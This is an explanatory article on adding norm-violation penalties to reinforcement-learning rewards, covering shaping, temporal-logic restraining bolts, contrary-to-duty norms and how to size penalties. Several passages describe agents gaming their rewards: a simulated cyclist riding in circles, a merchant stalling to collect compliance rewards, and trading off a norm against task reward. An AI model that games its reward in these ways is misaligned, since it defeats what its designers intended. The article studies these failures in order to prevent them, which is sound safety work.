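# Penalties for norm violations in the rewards of reinforcement-learning agents

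## What it means to add a penalty for breaking a norm

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, or a robot controlled by one, through trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Designers usually base the reward on a job, such as delivering a parcel or closing a support ticket. This leaves out most of what people expect of anyone doing the job, including that they avoid running over bystanders. One remedy is a norm penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule. Researchers have tried norm penalties on simulated cars, stock-trading programs and language models that operate a computer.

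### The learning agent

For example, *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) describes a simulated robot that starts in one corner of a room of 10 by 10 squares and has to fetch milk from the opposite corner. The state, meaning the situation the agent is in, is the square on which the robot stands. The actions are moves to the four neighbouring squares. The task reward, meaning the reward for the job before any norm is considered, is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other move. The quickest routes take 18 moves, of which the first 17 earn −1 each and the last earns 20, for a total of 3.

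Most agents count a late reward for less than an early one. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it lies in the future. The discounted return is the sum of all the rewards after this shrinking:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the 20 points for the milk are worth about 16.9 to a robot setting out on an 18-move route. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The milk robot examples below use γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

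A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. "Expected" matters because the same action may lead to different states by chance. Many algorithms search for the best policy by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, a standard method that Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis, sets out in full, the agent corrects the estimate after every move:

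Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the agent's new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of each correction. Each update moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the best return the agent expects from s′. Over many attempts, the effect of the milk spreads backwards, square by square, to the far corner of the room. The effect of a penalty spreads in the same way, so a trained agent can turn aside several moves before it would incur one.

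### Norms, violations and the formula

Wu and Lin also put sixteen babies in the room. Five are crying, and the robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square. The other eleven are quiet, and the robot hurts them by moving onto their squares. The task reward is the same in every case.

A norm is a rule about what an agent ought to do, ought not to do or may do, which the agent is physically able to break. A rule against entering an unlocked room is a norm, but a locked door is not, because the agent cannot go through it. Logicians sort norms into obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and treat a prohibition as an obligation not to do something. "Do not roll over quiet babies" is a prohibition, and "comfort a crying baby beside you" is an obligation. A permission cannot be broken, but it can create an exception to another norm.

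To turn a norm into a penalty, the designer needs a violation condition, a test that a machine can run to decide whether the agent has broken the norm. The designer also needs a penalty weight, the size of the penalty for one violation. The basic formula is then:

new reward = task reward − penalty weight × number of violations at that step

or, in symbols, r′ = r − λn. Where several norms apply, each can have a weight of its own, and the weight can grow with the offence. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), which deals with agents that plan their routes, borrows the points system of traffic law. On roads with a limit under 55 mph, the penalty for speeding is one point for an excess below 10 mph, two points from 10 to 19 mph, and three from 20 mph upwards.

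*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a stricter form of the formula. A second reward function returns a fixed negative value if a theorem prover can derive, from the norms and the facts of the current state, that the chosen action is forbidden, and zero otherwise.

The same idea is now used for language models. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) checks each action a model takes against a fixed set of rules. It keeps the reward for completing the task and adds a penalty of −λ to the text of any action that breaks a rule, such as a command that destroys files. The two signals are rescaled separately before they are combined, so λ does not convert directly into points of task reward. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks performed by typing commands to a computer, models trained on the outcome alone committed 3.71 violations per attempt, compared with 0.66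 for models trained with the penalty. Both groups completed only about one task in ten, so the experiment is good evidence about harm but weak evidence about how the penalty affects competence.

A violation can be defined by what the agent does or by the state it ends up in. Li and Shi's rules depend only on the action and the state before it. Under such a rule, an agent forbidden to phone customers at night commits a violation by dialling, regardless of the call's outcome. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the reward depends on what happens to the car. The agent receives 1.0 for reaching the goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

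A penalty on states can fall on an agent that did nothing wrong, as when another car drives into it. Penalizing actions instead avoids that unfairness but misses harm caused by actions the designer did not list. A state can also last for many steps, so the designer has to decide whether a car that spends ten steps off the road has committed one violation or ten. With a penalty of 0.75 per violation, the car would lose either 0.75 or 7.5. A condition can also test both the action and the state. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), an agent violates a prohibition when one of the listed actions leads to a state with the forbidden feature.

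### Two senses of "reward shaping"

Papers on norm penalties often describe them as reward shaping, a term with two meanings. In the narrow sense, a designer adds rewards to help the agent learn faster, intending to leave the best policy unchanged. In the loose sense, shaping is any change to the reward that alters behaviour. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) uses both senses. It introduces shaping as a way to find the best policy sooner, then uses it to steer a simulated stock trader away from spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The method multiplies the reward for a profitable trade by one minus the output of a spoofing detector. The trader still made a profit but gave up the most profitable strategy, so the penalty had changed which policy was best.

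Shaping in the narrow sense can accidentally change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles near the start. Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Every move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so an agent can gain 1 per round trip indefinitely by moving back and forth without reaching the goal.

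Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each move from s to s′ the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy then stays the same. The reason is visible once the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … are written out with their discounts:

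[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each term from γΦ(s₁) onward, except the last, occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. In a task that ends, the designer can remove it by giving the final state a potential of zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent began, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

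For the milk robot, the potential could be minus the distance to the milk. The robot would then earn an extra point for each step closer and lose one for each step away, so it would gain nothing by riding in circles. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit a similar result to Porteus in 1975. Ng and his co-authors added a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

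A norm penalty is one of these other kinds. Suppose a designer did write the rule about quiet babies as a potential, with −λ on their squares and zero everywhere else. Rolling onto a baby would subtract λ from the reward and rolling off would add it back, so the agent would lose nothing overall by breaking the norm. A working norm penalty has to leave a lasting loss, which the telescoping sum rules out. Designers add a norm penalty because they fear that the best policy for the task breaks the norm. They want that policy to stop being the best, so a guarantee that it will remain the best doesn't help them.

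It matters whether a penalty expresses a norm or only gives the agent a hint about how to reach its goal. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications and judged that 13 used rewards that included hints about how to drive. One of these was a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to reward outcomes and leave the means to the agent. Norm penalties can fit that advice even though many norms concern conduct, because people care about some conduct for its own sake. People mind being phoned at midnight even if the call resolves their dispute, so the designer should care about the timing of the call too, though few people mind a lane change in itself. A reasonable test is whether the violation would still matter if everything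 else had turned out well. If it would not, the penalty is a hint, and a potential-based bonus is a safer way to give it.

### A price or a prohibition

A norm penalty is one term in the agent's return, and the agent will incur it whenever doing so gives a higher total. Suppose, in a slightly modified version of Wu and Lin's room, that every 18-move route crosses one quiet baby and the shortest clear route takes 20 moves. The clear route returns 1, and the short route returns 3 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the robot correctly maximizes its return by crossing the baby, since 2 is more than 1. With any weight above 2, it takes the clear route. But if the furniture is moved so that the clear route takes 22 moves, that route's return falls to −1, and a robot with a penalty weight of 3 goes back to crossing the baby for a return of 0.

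The penalty therefore lets the agent break the norm whenever it gains more reward by doing so than it loses, while people usually mean a norm as a prohibition. The parents have not agreed to let the robot through in exchange for three points. Alcaraz accepts that an agent may balance moral values against its task, where compromise is normal, but objects to treating compliance with norms as a "negotiable preference". *Ethically compliant sequential decision making* (2021) raises two related objections to putting ethics into an agent's objective: it requires converting between things that have no common measure, and small changes to the objective can produce large changes in behaviour. The robot is also an example of the second problem, because its behaviour changes when the weight passes 2 and is otherwise unaffected by the weight.

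Published rewards often set the penalty very low. With the driving reward of 1.0 and 0.75 described above, a car that collides once and still reaches its goal nets 0.25, compared with zero for staying parked. Even if every collision also prevented the car from reaching its goal, driving would have a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashed on fewer than 57 per cent of trips. Knox and colleagues made this kind of calculation for nine published reward functions, ignoring discounting. Seven of them ranked a drive that ends in a crash halfway above staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine gave a higher expected reward for driving than for staying parked when the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not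 apply.

A large enough penalty can have the same effect as a prohibition. Neufeld, drawing on a theorem by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, states that if some policy minimises penalties from every state, then there is a penalty weight for which the optimal policy also does so and performs the task best among such policies. The result does not specify that weight, and setting it too high too early in training can teach an agent to stay still. Some designers set a separate limit on violations instead of trading them off against task reward. A penalty of any size also has no effect on behaviour that the violation condition does not cover.

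### Early work

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, assumed one true ethical scoring of outcomes, which the agent had to discover, rather than penalising violations of stated norms. In their Burning Room problem, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. Fetching the object earns 10 by the short route and 6 by the long, safe route. Losing the robot subtracts 20 if the owner values it more than the object and 5 if not, and asking the owner subtracts 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire. On their figures, however, without discounting, asking beats the long route only if the robot thinks it more than 62.5 per cent likely that the owner prefers the object.

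Wu and Lin came closer to a norm penalty. They compared the agent's policy with one derived from records of human behaviour, which a program had generated by random walks under ethical rules. The agent lost reward for taking an action that humans almost never take if its own policy gave that action a higher probability than the human policy did. It gained reward for taking an action that humans are very likely to take if its own policy gave that action a lower probability. Both amounts grew in proportion to the difference between the two policies. Their milk robot learned to avoid quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than the simulated humans did. In a driving version, the agent hit far fewer injured cats with no significant loss of reward, though it scored slightly worse when the task was to pick up elderly people stranded in traffic. The experiments show that an agent can learn a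 norm that is present in the data, but not whether records of real people would contain it. Neufeld, who surveyed this literature in 2022, found little discussion of how or why designers chose which actions to reward or punish.

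## Writing a norm as a condition that triggers a penalty

A list of forbidden actions is enough for simple norms, but many norms depend on what has already happened. For example, a driver who has hit a parked car has duties that other drivers do not. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, can describe when an agent has broken such a norm. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan write a violation condition in temporal logic for each norm and give each condition its own penalty. They call the set of these pairs of conditions and penalties a normative restraining bolt.

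Their test bed is a computer game in which a merchant travels from its home to a market, extracting wood from trees and ore from rocks on the way. The merchant earns reward for each resource it gathers and each one it unloads at the market, and loses reward for unloading anywhere else. When bandits attack in dangerous areas, the merchant can fight, buy them off by unloading its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in this version. When trained on the task reward alone, the merchant takes the route with the most resources and fights the bandits.

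### From labels to a penalty

Suppose a merchant must get from home to the market before sunset. The designer first needs a labelling function, which lists the facts that are true in each state, such as "home" (the merchant is at home), "market" and "sundown". The list also includes the merchant's chosen action, so that norms can apply to actions as well as states.

In an earlier study, *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni could use only state labels, so they had to describe extracting wood as a change from a state labelled "at a tree" to one labelled "at wood". A ban on that change would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where cut wood already lay.

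In a game, the program supplies the labels, but a robot would have to work them out from its sensors. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026), which extends the method to neural networks, suggests using software that detects objects in images. Any mistake in the labels would then make the penalty wrong too. For example, if the software failed to detect a pedestrian, the agent would incur no penalty for driving too close.

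The next step is to write the violation condition. In temporal logic, ◇ means "at some point", U means "until", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The condition for the sunset norm is

◇(home ∧ (¬market U sundown))

In words, at some point the merchant is at home, and from then on it is not at the market until the sun is down.

Software then converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as it reads the labels for each step. The sunset norm needs three:

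- Waiting: no duty is in force. If the merchant is at home before sunset, the automaton moves to Pending.
- Pending: the merchant has yet to reach the market. If it arrives in time, the automaton returns to Waiting. If the sun goes down first, the automaton moves to Violation.
- Violation: the merchant has missed the deadline.

The designer adds the automaton's state to what the agent observes. A merchant on the road late in the day may or may not have visited the market already, and its square and the hour may not show which. Without the automaton's state, it could not tell whether it still had a duty to fulfil, and a single estimate Q(s, a) would cover two situations with different penalties. With the state included, the agent learns a separate estimate for each situation, and ordinary Q-learning works again.

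Finally, the designer subtracts the penalty. If q stands for the current states of all the automata, one for each norm, the new reward is

R′(q, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ λᵢ

where the sum runs over the norms whose automata reach Violation on that step, and λᵢ is the penalty weight of norm i. With a penalty of 50 for missing the sunset deadline, the trained merchant took a shorter and less profitable route and arrived in time.

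The added memory makes learning harder, because the number of situations grows with every automaton. Ten norms whose automata each have two states in regular use could multiply that number by 1,024. In the worst case, an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula. But most norms produce small automata, according to Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025; MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning).

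### Prohibitions and deadlines

The table gives violation conditions for three common kinds of norm. In each, β is the situation that brings the norm into force, α is what the norm is about, and δ is the deadline.

| Norm | Violation in words | Violation in temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: when β holds, do not do α | At some point β holds and the agent does α | ◇(β ∧ α) |
| Duty to keep α up from β until δ | At some point β holds, and α then fails before the duty has ended | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
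| Duty to achieve α after β and before δ | At some point β holds, and α then stays false until δ arrives | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

A designer can derive the condition that triggers a penalty by writing compliance as a formula and negating it. For a plain duty to do α whenever β holds, compliance is □(β → α), where □ means "always" and → means "if … then". Its negation is the violation condition ◇(β ∧ ¬α), which means that at some point β holds and α does not.

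The formulas specify details that the verbal definitions omit. An agent with a duty to maintain something must do so through the step when the deadline arrives, while an agent with a duty to achieve something must succeed before that step. A duty to achieve something also cannot be violated unless the deadline arrives. If a training run ends before then, a merchant that never left home has not met the violation condition. Designers therefore need runs that last past the deadline, or a condition that treats the end of the run as a deadline.

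Logicians have disagreed about whether temporal logic can represent norms. Governatori argued in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) that linear temporal logic, the kind used here, may be unsuitable for checking compliance with norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) replied in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that his argument works only against one translation, in which "obligatory" becomes "always true" and "permitted" becomes "eventually true".

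Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni later proved that no formula can stand for an obligation itself. Suppose a formula meant "α is obligatory" and was true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation would mean "α is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the negation would be true of every run, and a compliant run would make both the formula and its negation true. A formula that only describes compliant behaviour avoids this contradiction, because its negation means that a violation occurs. A penalty needs only that description, so the proof does not rule out penalties.

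### Penalizing repeated violations

Every condition in the table begins with "at some point", so once it becomes true it stays true. Without further changes, the automaton would remain in Violation for the rest of the run. A merchant that had entered one dangerous area would then incur the same penalty on every later step whatever it did, so the penalty would give it no reason to avoid a second dangerous area.

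Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For prohibitions and for duties to achieve something, it returns to its initial state. For duties to maintain something, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty still applies and the agent can keep violating it. An agent that misses a deadline thus receives one penalty, while a robot that must move slowly through a hospital ward receives ten penalties for ten steps at high speed.

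Resetting to the previous state can let later violations go unpenalized when the first violation begins at the same moment as the duty. Suppose the duty to move slowly starts on the step when the robot enters the ward, and the robot enters fast. The automaton goes directly from its initial state to Violation and then returns to the initial state, in which no duty is in force. The robot receives one penalty and can speed through the rest of the ward without another. The designer can prevent this by using "inside the ward" as the trigger instead of "entering the ward", so that the duty begins again on every step.

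### Why rewarding compliance fails

The original restraining bolt, described in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), adds a reward when the agent's behaviour satisfies a formula. It is named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, and it has its own sensors. In one simulation, a robot had to serve every guest at a party exactly one drink and one snack, without giving alcohol to minors. The robot could not identify guests or remember whom it had served. The bolt kept track of both and gave the robot only the reward and the state of the automaton that tracked the formula.

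The robot learned to serve two guests correctly after about a minute of simulation. The guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which seat should not receive alcohol. It might well have failed if the guests had swapped seats after training. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that a trained agent will satisfy the formulas, partly because a designer can write a formula that no agent could satisfy.

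The robot's job had a natural end, and each run stopped once it had satisfied the formula. Conditional norms usually have no such end. "If pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is logically true whenever there are no pedestrians. A car rewarded for making the rule true would earn reward on every step of an empty road. It might then learn to prolong its journey, as AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains.

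Neufeld and colleagues use a small version of the merchant game to show that sometimes no size of reward avoids this problem. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, with one rock and one tree ahead. Extracting a resource earns 50, and each resource unloaded at the market earns 100. The norm forbids extracting wood from trees, and the designer adds a reward r for every step on which the merchant does not break it. There are three paths to compare:

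- Obey: the merchant fights its way out, extracts the ore and sells it.
- Violate: the merchant fights its way out, extracts both ore and wood, and sells both.
- Stall: the merchant stays in the dangerous area and keeps trying to escape. After 15 failed attempts it loses 50.

With discount factor γ, their values are

Obey = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

Violate = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

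Stall = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rγ⁴ − 50γ⁴ − 100γ¹⁰, so obeying beats violating only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

The right-hand side is the wood's value at extraction, counting 50 immediately and another 100 six steps later. With γ = 0.9, it comes to 103.1.

Stalling lasts five steps longer than obeying and so collects the reward five more times. Obeying beats stalling only if those five rewards are worth less than what the merchant gains by doing its job:

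r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

With γ = 0.9, r must be below 60.0 to keep the merchant from stalling. Protecting the tree requires r above 103.1, so a reward large enough to do that also makes the merchant stall.

Now suppose that the designer drops the reward and subtracts a penalty λ when the merchant extracts wood. The same three paths are worth

Obey = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ = 75.4

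Violate = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ − λγ⁴ = 143.0 − 0.656λ

Stall = −50γ¹⁵ = −10.3

Obeying beats violating if λ is above 103.1, the same threshold as before. But λ has no upper limit here, because it does not appear in the value of stalling. The table compares the two methods at λ = 104.

| Path | Task reward only | With a reward of 104 per compliant step | With a penalty of 104 per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
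| Obey | 75.4 | 752.7 | 75.4 |
| Violate | 143.0 | 752.2 | 74.8 |
| Stall | −10.3 | 815.6 | −10.3 |

The published calculation assumes that the merchant loses the compliance reward only on the step when it extracts the wood, and starts earning it again on the next. Otherwise, the merchant would lose the reward for the rest of the journey after one violation. The lower limit would then fall to 22.0, and the path that obeys the norm would be the best of the three for any reward between 22.0 and 60.0.

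That still would not fix the method, because the merchant has a fourth option, which is to make a few failed escape attempts, collect the reward for each, and then leave and obey the norm. If failed attempts have no downside before the fifteenth, this is better than leaving at once whenever r is above 21.6. Under a penalty, delay only postpones the 75.4 and so reduces its value.

A different discount factor can help. At γ = 0.8, the limits for the three original paths are 76.2 and 123.3, so some rewards satisfy both. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned γ for the task. The penalty works only if there is a worthwhile way to obey. If the obedient path were closed, any penalty above 233.7 would make stalling better than violating.

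### Exceptions

Suppose that the merchant must not extract wood, with an exception if it has none. One way to handle this is to build the exception into the violation condition:

◇(tree ∧ carrying ∧ extract)

where "carrying" means that the merchant already has wood. The designer then has to think of every exception before writing the norm, which can be tedious for a long list.

Neufeld and colleagues instead keep the general ban and refund the penalty when the exception applies:

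◇(tree ∧ extract), penalty 100

◇(tree ∧ ¬carrying ∧ extract), reward 100

The first time the merchant extracts wood, the refund cancels the penalty. The second time, it already has wood, so it incurs the full penalty of 100. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once. The refund has to match the penalty. A refund of 80 would discourage something the merchant is allowed to do, while a refund of 120 would add 20 to its reward for using its permission.

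Keeping the exception separate also makes it easier to change. In the 2025 follow-up, the permission took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, extracted wood from the second, and obeyed the ban from then on.

### Contrary-to-duty obligations

A contrary-to-duty obligation says what to do once another norm has been broken. In the standard philosophical example, you should not kill, but if you do, you should kill gently. AIhub gives a more everyday example, in which a car should keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, but if the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front.

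In the merchant game, the first norm is to stay out of dangerous areas. The second is to unload if bandits attack there. Neufeld and colleagues give each its own penalty:

◇danger, penalty 5

◇(danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), penalty 120

In this setup, the merchant had to keep moving towards the market, which forced it through one dangerous area. It unloaded its goods there, as the second norm requires. It could then choose whether to enter a second dangerous area, and it went around, although the way through offered more resources. The penalty for entering can be small partly because a merchant that enters and obeys the second norm also loses its goods. The penalty for refusing to unload has to outweigh the value of those goods.

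A single formula for both norms would not produce this behaviour. The obvious attempt requires the merchant to comply with both:

□¬danger ∧ □((danger ∧ attack) → unload)

The second half of the formula applies only when the merchant is in danger, which the first half rules out. Any run that satisfies the first half therefore satisfies the second automatically, so the whole formula is equivalent to □¬danger and imposes no duty to unload. Once the merchant has entered a dangerous area, the formula is false whatever the merchant does next, so the merchant has no reason to unload.

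Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove this in general and also examine a weaker standard, under which an agent complies if it makes up for each violation by fulfilling that violation's contrary-to-duty obligation. The first norm then usually disappears. A merchant could walk through every dangerous area as long as it unloaded each time, just as a murderer could comply by killing gently. On their map, the strict formula kept the merchant from leaving its home area, while the weaker one let it pass through both dangerous areas. They worked out these paths by hand instead of training an agent on the formulas.

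Separate penalties avoid both outcomes because they can penalize a worse run more than a bad one. The table shows the penalties for the step when the merchant responds to the bandits.

| Behaviour | Single strict formula | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out of danger | Satisfied | 0 |
| Enters, and unloads when attacked | Violated | 5 |
| Enters, and fights when attacked | Violated | 125 |

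The case studies with penalties of 50, of 100, and of 5 and 120 each describe the route of a merchant trained for 5,000 episodes. The conditions can produce the intended behaviour in a small, predictable world, but the case studies do not show how often they would do so elsewhere. Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties by trial and error, though the 2025 follow-up computes the smallest weights that enforce a ranking of norms.

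### Deriving violations with a theorem prover

With a restraining bolt, the designer has to work out what counts as a violation, whereas in Neufeld's 2022 method a theorem prover does this. The designer writes the norms in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which one rule can override another. The designer can then directly state exceptions and priorities, as well as definitions such as "unloading during an attack counts as negotiating". If the merchant has a duty to negotiate, the prover can infer that unloading during an attack fulfils it.

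That method's fixed penalty caused problems with contrary-to-duty obligations when Neufeld (2024) used it to train the merchant in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*. Every action available in a dangerous area broke the norm against being there, so fighting and unloading incurred the same penalty. The merchant fought because fighting let it keep its goods.

Neufeld's solution is violation counting, in which the prover also counts how many norms each action breaks. The agent first narrows its options to the actions with the lowest expected penalties over the whole run. From those, it keeps the ones that break the fewest norms immediately, and it uses the task reward only to choose among those that remain. With this method, the merchant chose to unload, because fighting broke two norms and unloading broke one. No task reward can outweigh a violation under this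 procedure, and the designer does not have to choose penalty weights.

The number of norms a step breaks matters only when actions tie on long-run penalties, and a step that breaks three norms still gets the same penalty as a step that breaks one. Discounting aside, the agent would therefore prefer one step that breaks three norms to two steps that break one each.

The procedure can also make an agent break a norm deliberately. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant chose to enter the second because going around it would have meant entering two others. This is sensible if the aim is to minimize violations, but harder to accept for norms whose violations people do not think of as something to minimize. Few people would excuse a broken promise because it prevented two others.

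Running the prover throughout training is slow. In Neufeld's tests, 3,000 training episodes took 4,542 milliseconds with the prover running at every step, but 21 milliseconds with a precomputed table of how many norms each action would break under each combination of relevant labels. Building the table took 484 milliseconds and had to be done only once. But the table doubles in size with each new label. For an agent with seven actions, it needs 7,168 entries for ten labels and about 7.5 billion for thirty.

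The prover also cannot handle deadlines, such as the one in the sunset norm. A restraining bolt can, because it only needs to look up the automaton's next state. The two approaches can be combined. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni ran the prover before training to find every combination of labels that breaks a norm, then wrote a temporal formula to rule them all out. Their single formula did not preserve the contrary-to-duty obligation, but a designer could use the same procedure to write a separate condition, with its own penalty, for each norm.

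## Working out how large the penalty must be

In the small merchant game, a penalty for extracting wood worked once it exceeded 103.1, the wood's value to the merchant. Any norm penalty must likewise be large enough that the agent expects to lose more from a violation, after discounting, than it gains. With one norm and a few routes, a designer can calculate this by hand. With several norms, the right size for each penalty depends on the others, and researchers have developed an exact method for computing them together.

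### The break-even rule

Suppose a delivery robot must keep at least a metre away from pedestrians. A shortcut through a crowded arcade always breaks the norm and earns a task reward of 30. The lawful route along the street earns 20, but it breaks the norm by accident one time in ten, when somebody steps out of a doorway. Staying at home earns 0. The violation condition relies on imperfect sensors and detects only a quarter of violations. With a penalty weight of λ, the three choices are worth

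Shortcut = 30 − 0.25λ

Lawful route = 20 − 0.1 × 0.25λ = 20 − 0.025λ

Home = 0

The lawful route beats the shortcut when 0.225λ is more than 10, so λ must exceed about 44.4. It beats staying at home only when 0.025λ is less than 20, so λ must be below 800.

| Penalty weight | Shortcut | Lawful route | Home | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 100 | 5 | 17.5 | 0 | Lawful route |
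| 900 | −195 | −2.5 | 0 | Home |

With perfect detection and no accidents, any penalty above 10 would have been enough. Missed violations account for most of the increase, because a penalty that the agent expects only one time in four must be four times as large to have the same effect.

In general, let g be the extra task reward from the violation and R the task reward of the lawful route. Let m be the expected number of detected violations on the lawful route, and M the expected number on the forbidden one. If staying at home earns nothing and breaks no norm, the two limits are

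g / (M − m) < λ < R / m

A penalty can satisfy both limits only if the lawful route earns more task reward per detected violation than the forbidden one. Here the lawful route earns 800 and the forbidden shortcut earns 120, so a wide range of penalties satisfies both. If the lawful route broke the norm by accident more than two-thirds of the time, no penalty would make the robot choose it.

Better detection lowers both limits by the same factor. Detecting half of all violations would reduce them to 22.2 and 400. Halving the number of accidents instead would give limits of 42.1 and 1,600. A designer worried about the upper limit should therefore look first at reducing accidental violations on the lawful route, or at defining the violation condition to exclude them.

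In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that every penalty above some finite size makes the best policy both safe and as good at its task as safety allows. Their proof concerns predictable systems that start where failure is avoidable. A safe policy in such a system has no accidents, so m is zero and the upper limit on the penalty disappears.

They still recommend the smallest penalty that suffices, because very large ones can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar drawback in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava, and where a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. Among penalties from 0 to 5, the larger ones made the agent take longer to settle on a policy.

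### Delayed penalties

If the penalty arrives k steps after the violation, the agent discounts it by γᵏ, and both limits rise by a factor of 1/γᵏ. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of ten steps, the robot's limits of 44.4 and 800 become about 127 and 2,294.

The range can also shrink if the delay affects only one of the routes. Suppose the robot learns of accidents in the street at once, but learns of violations in the arcade ten steps later, when software reviews the camera footage. The lower limit then rises to about 161, while the upper limit stays at 800. Once the delay reaches 19 steps, no penalty makes the lawful route the best choice. If training uses recorded runs, the designer can avoid the problem by entering the penalty at the step when the violation happened.

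Sometimes the environment itself puts a delay between a decision and the violation it causes. A car that is going too fast may be unable to stop for a pedestrian it has not yet reached, so the decision that made the collision unavoidable came several steps earlier. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a large enough penalty for this case. They assume that the violation follows within H steps of the decision that makes it unavoidable, and that the agent receives a penalty of C on every step from then on.

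An agent that takes the fatal decision can earn at most the highest task reward, r_max, on each of the first H steps. Its discounted return is therefore at most

[r_max (1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least the lowest task reward, r_min, on every step, for a return of at least r_min / (1 − γ). Safety is the better choice whenever

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For task rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of ten steps, C must exceed 0.106 if γ is 0.99, 1.87 if γ is 0.9, and 1,023 if γ is 0.5. A short-sighted agent therefore needs a much larger penalty to prevent a violation only ten steps away.

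The formula is conservative because it compares the best that could happen before a violation with the worst that could happen without one. But it needs only the range of rewards, the discount factor and an estimate of H. Thomas and colleagues built it into a learning algorithm for simulated walking and running robots, using γ = 0.99 and H = 10. The robots performed about as well as those trained with several other safety methods and committed far fewer violations.

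### Penalties per event and per step

The C in that formula is a loss on every step, but many training programs end the run at a violation and subtract the penalty once. That single penalty has to equal the whole discounted series, C / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the 0.106 per step becomes 10.6, so using 0.106 in such a program would make the penalty a hundred times too small.

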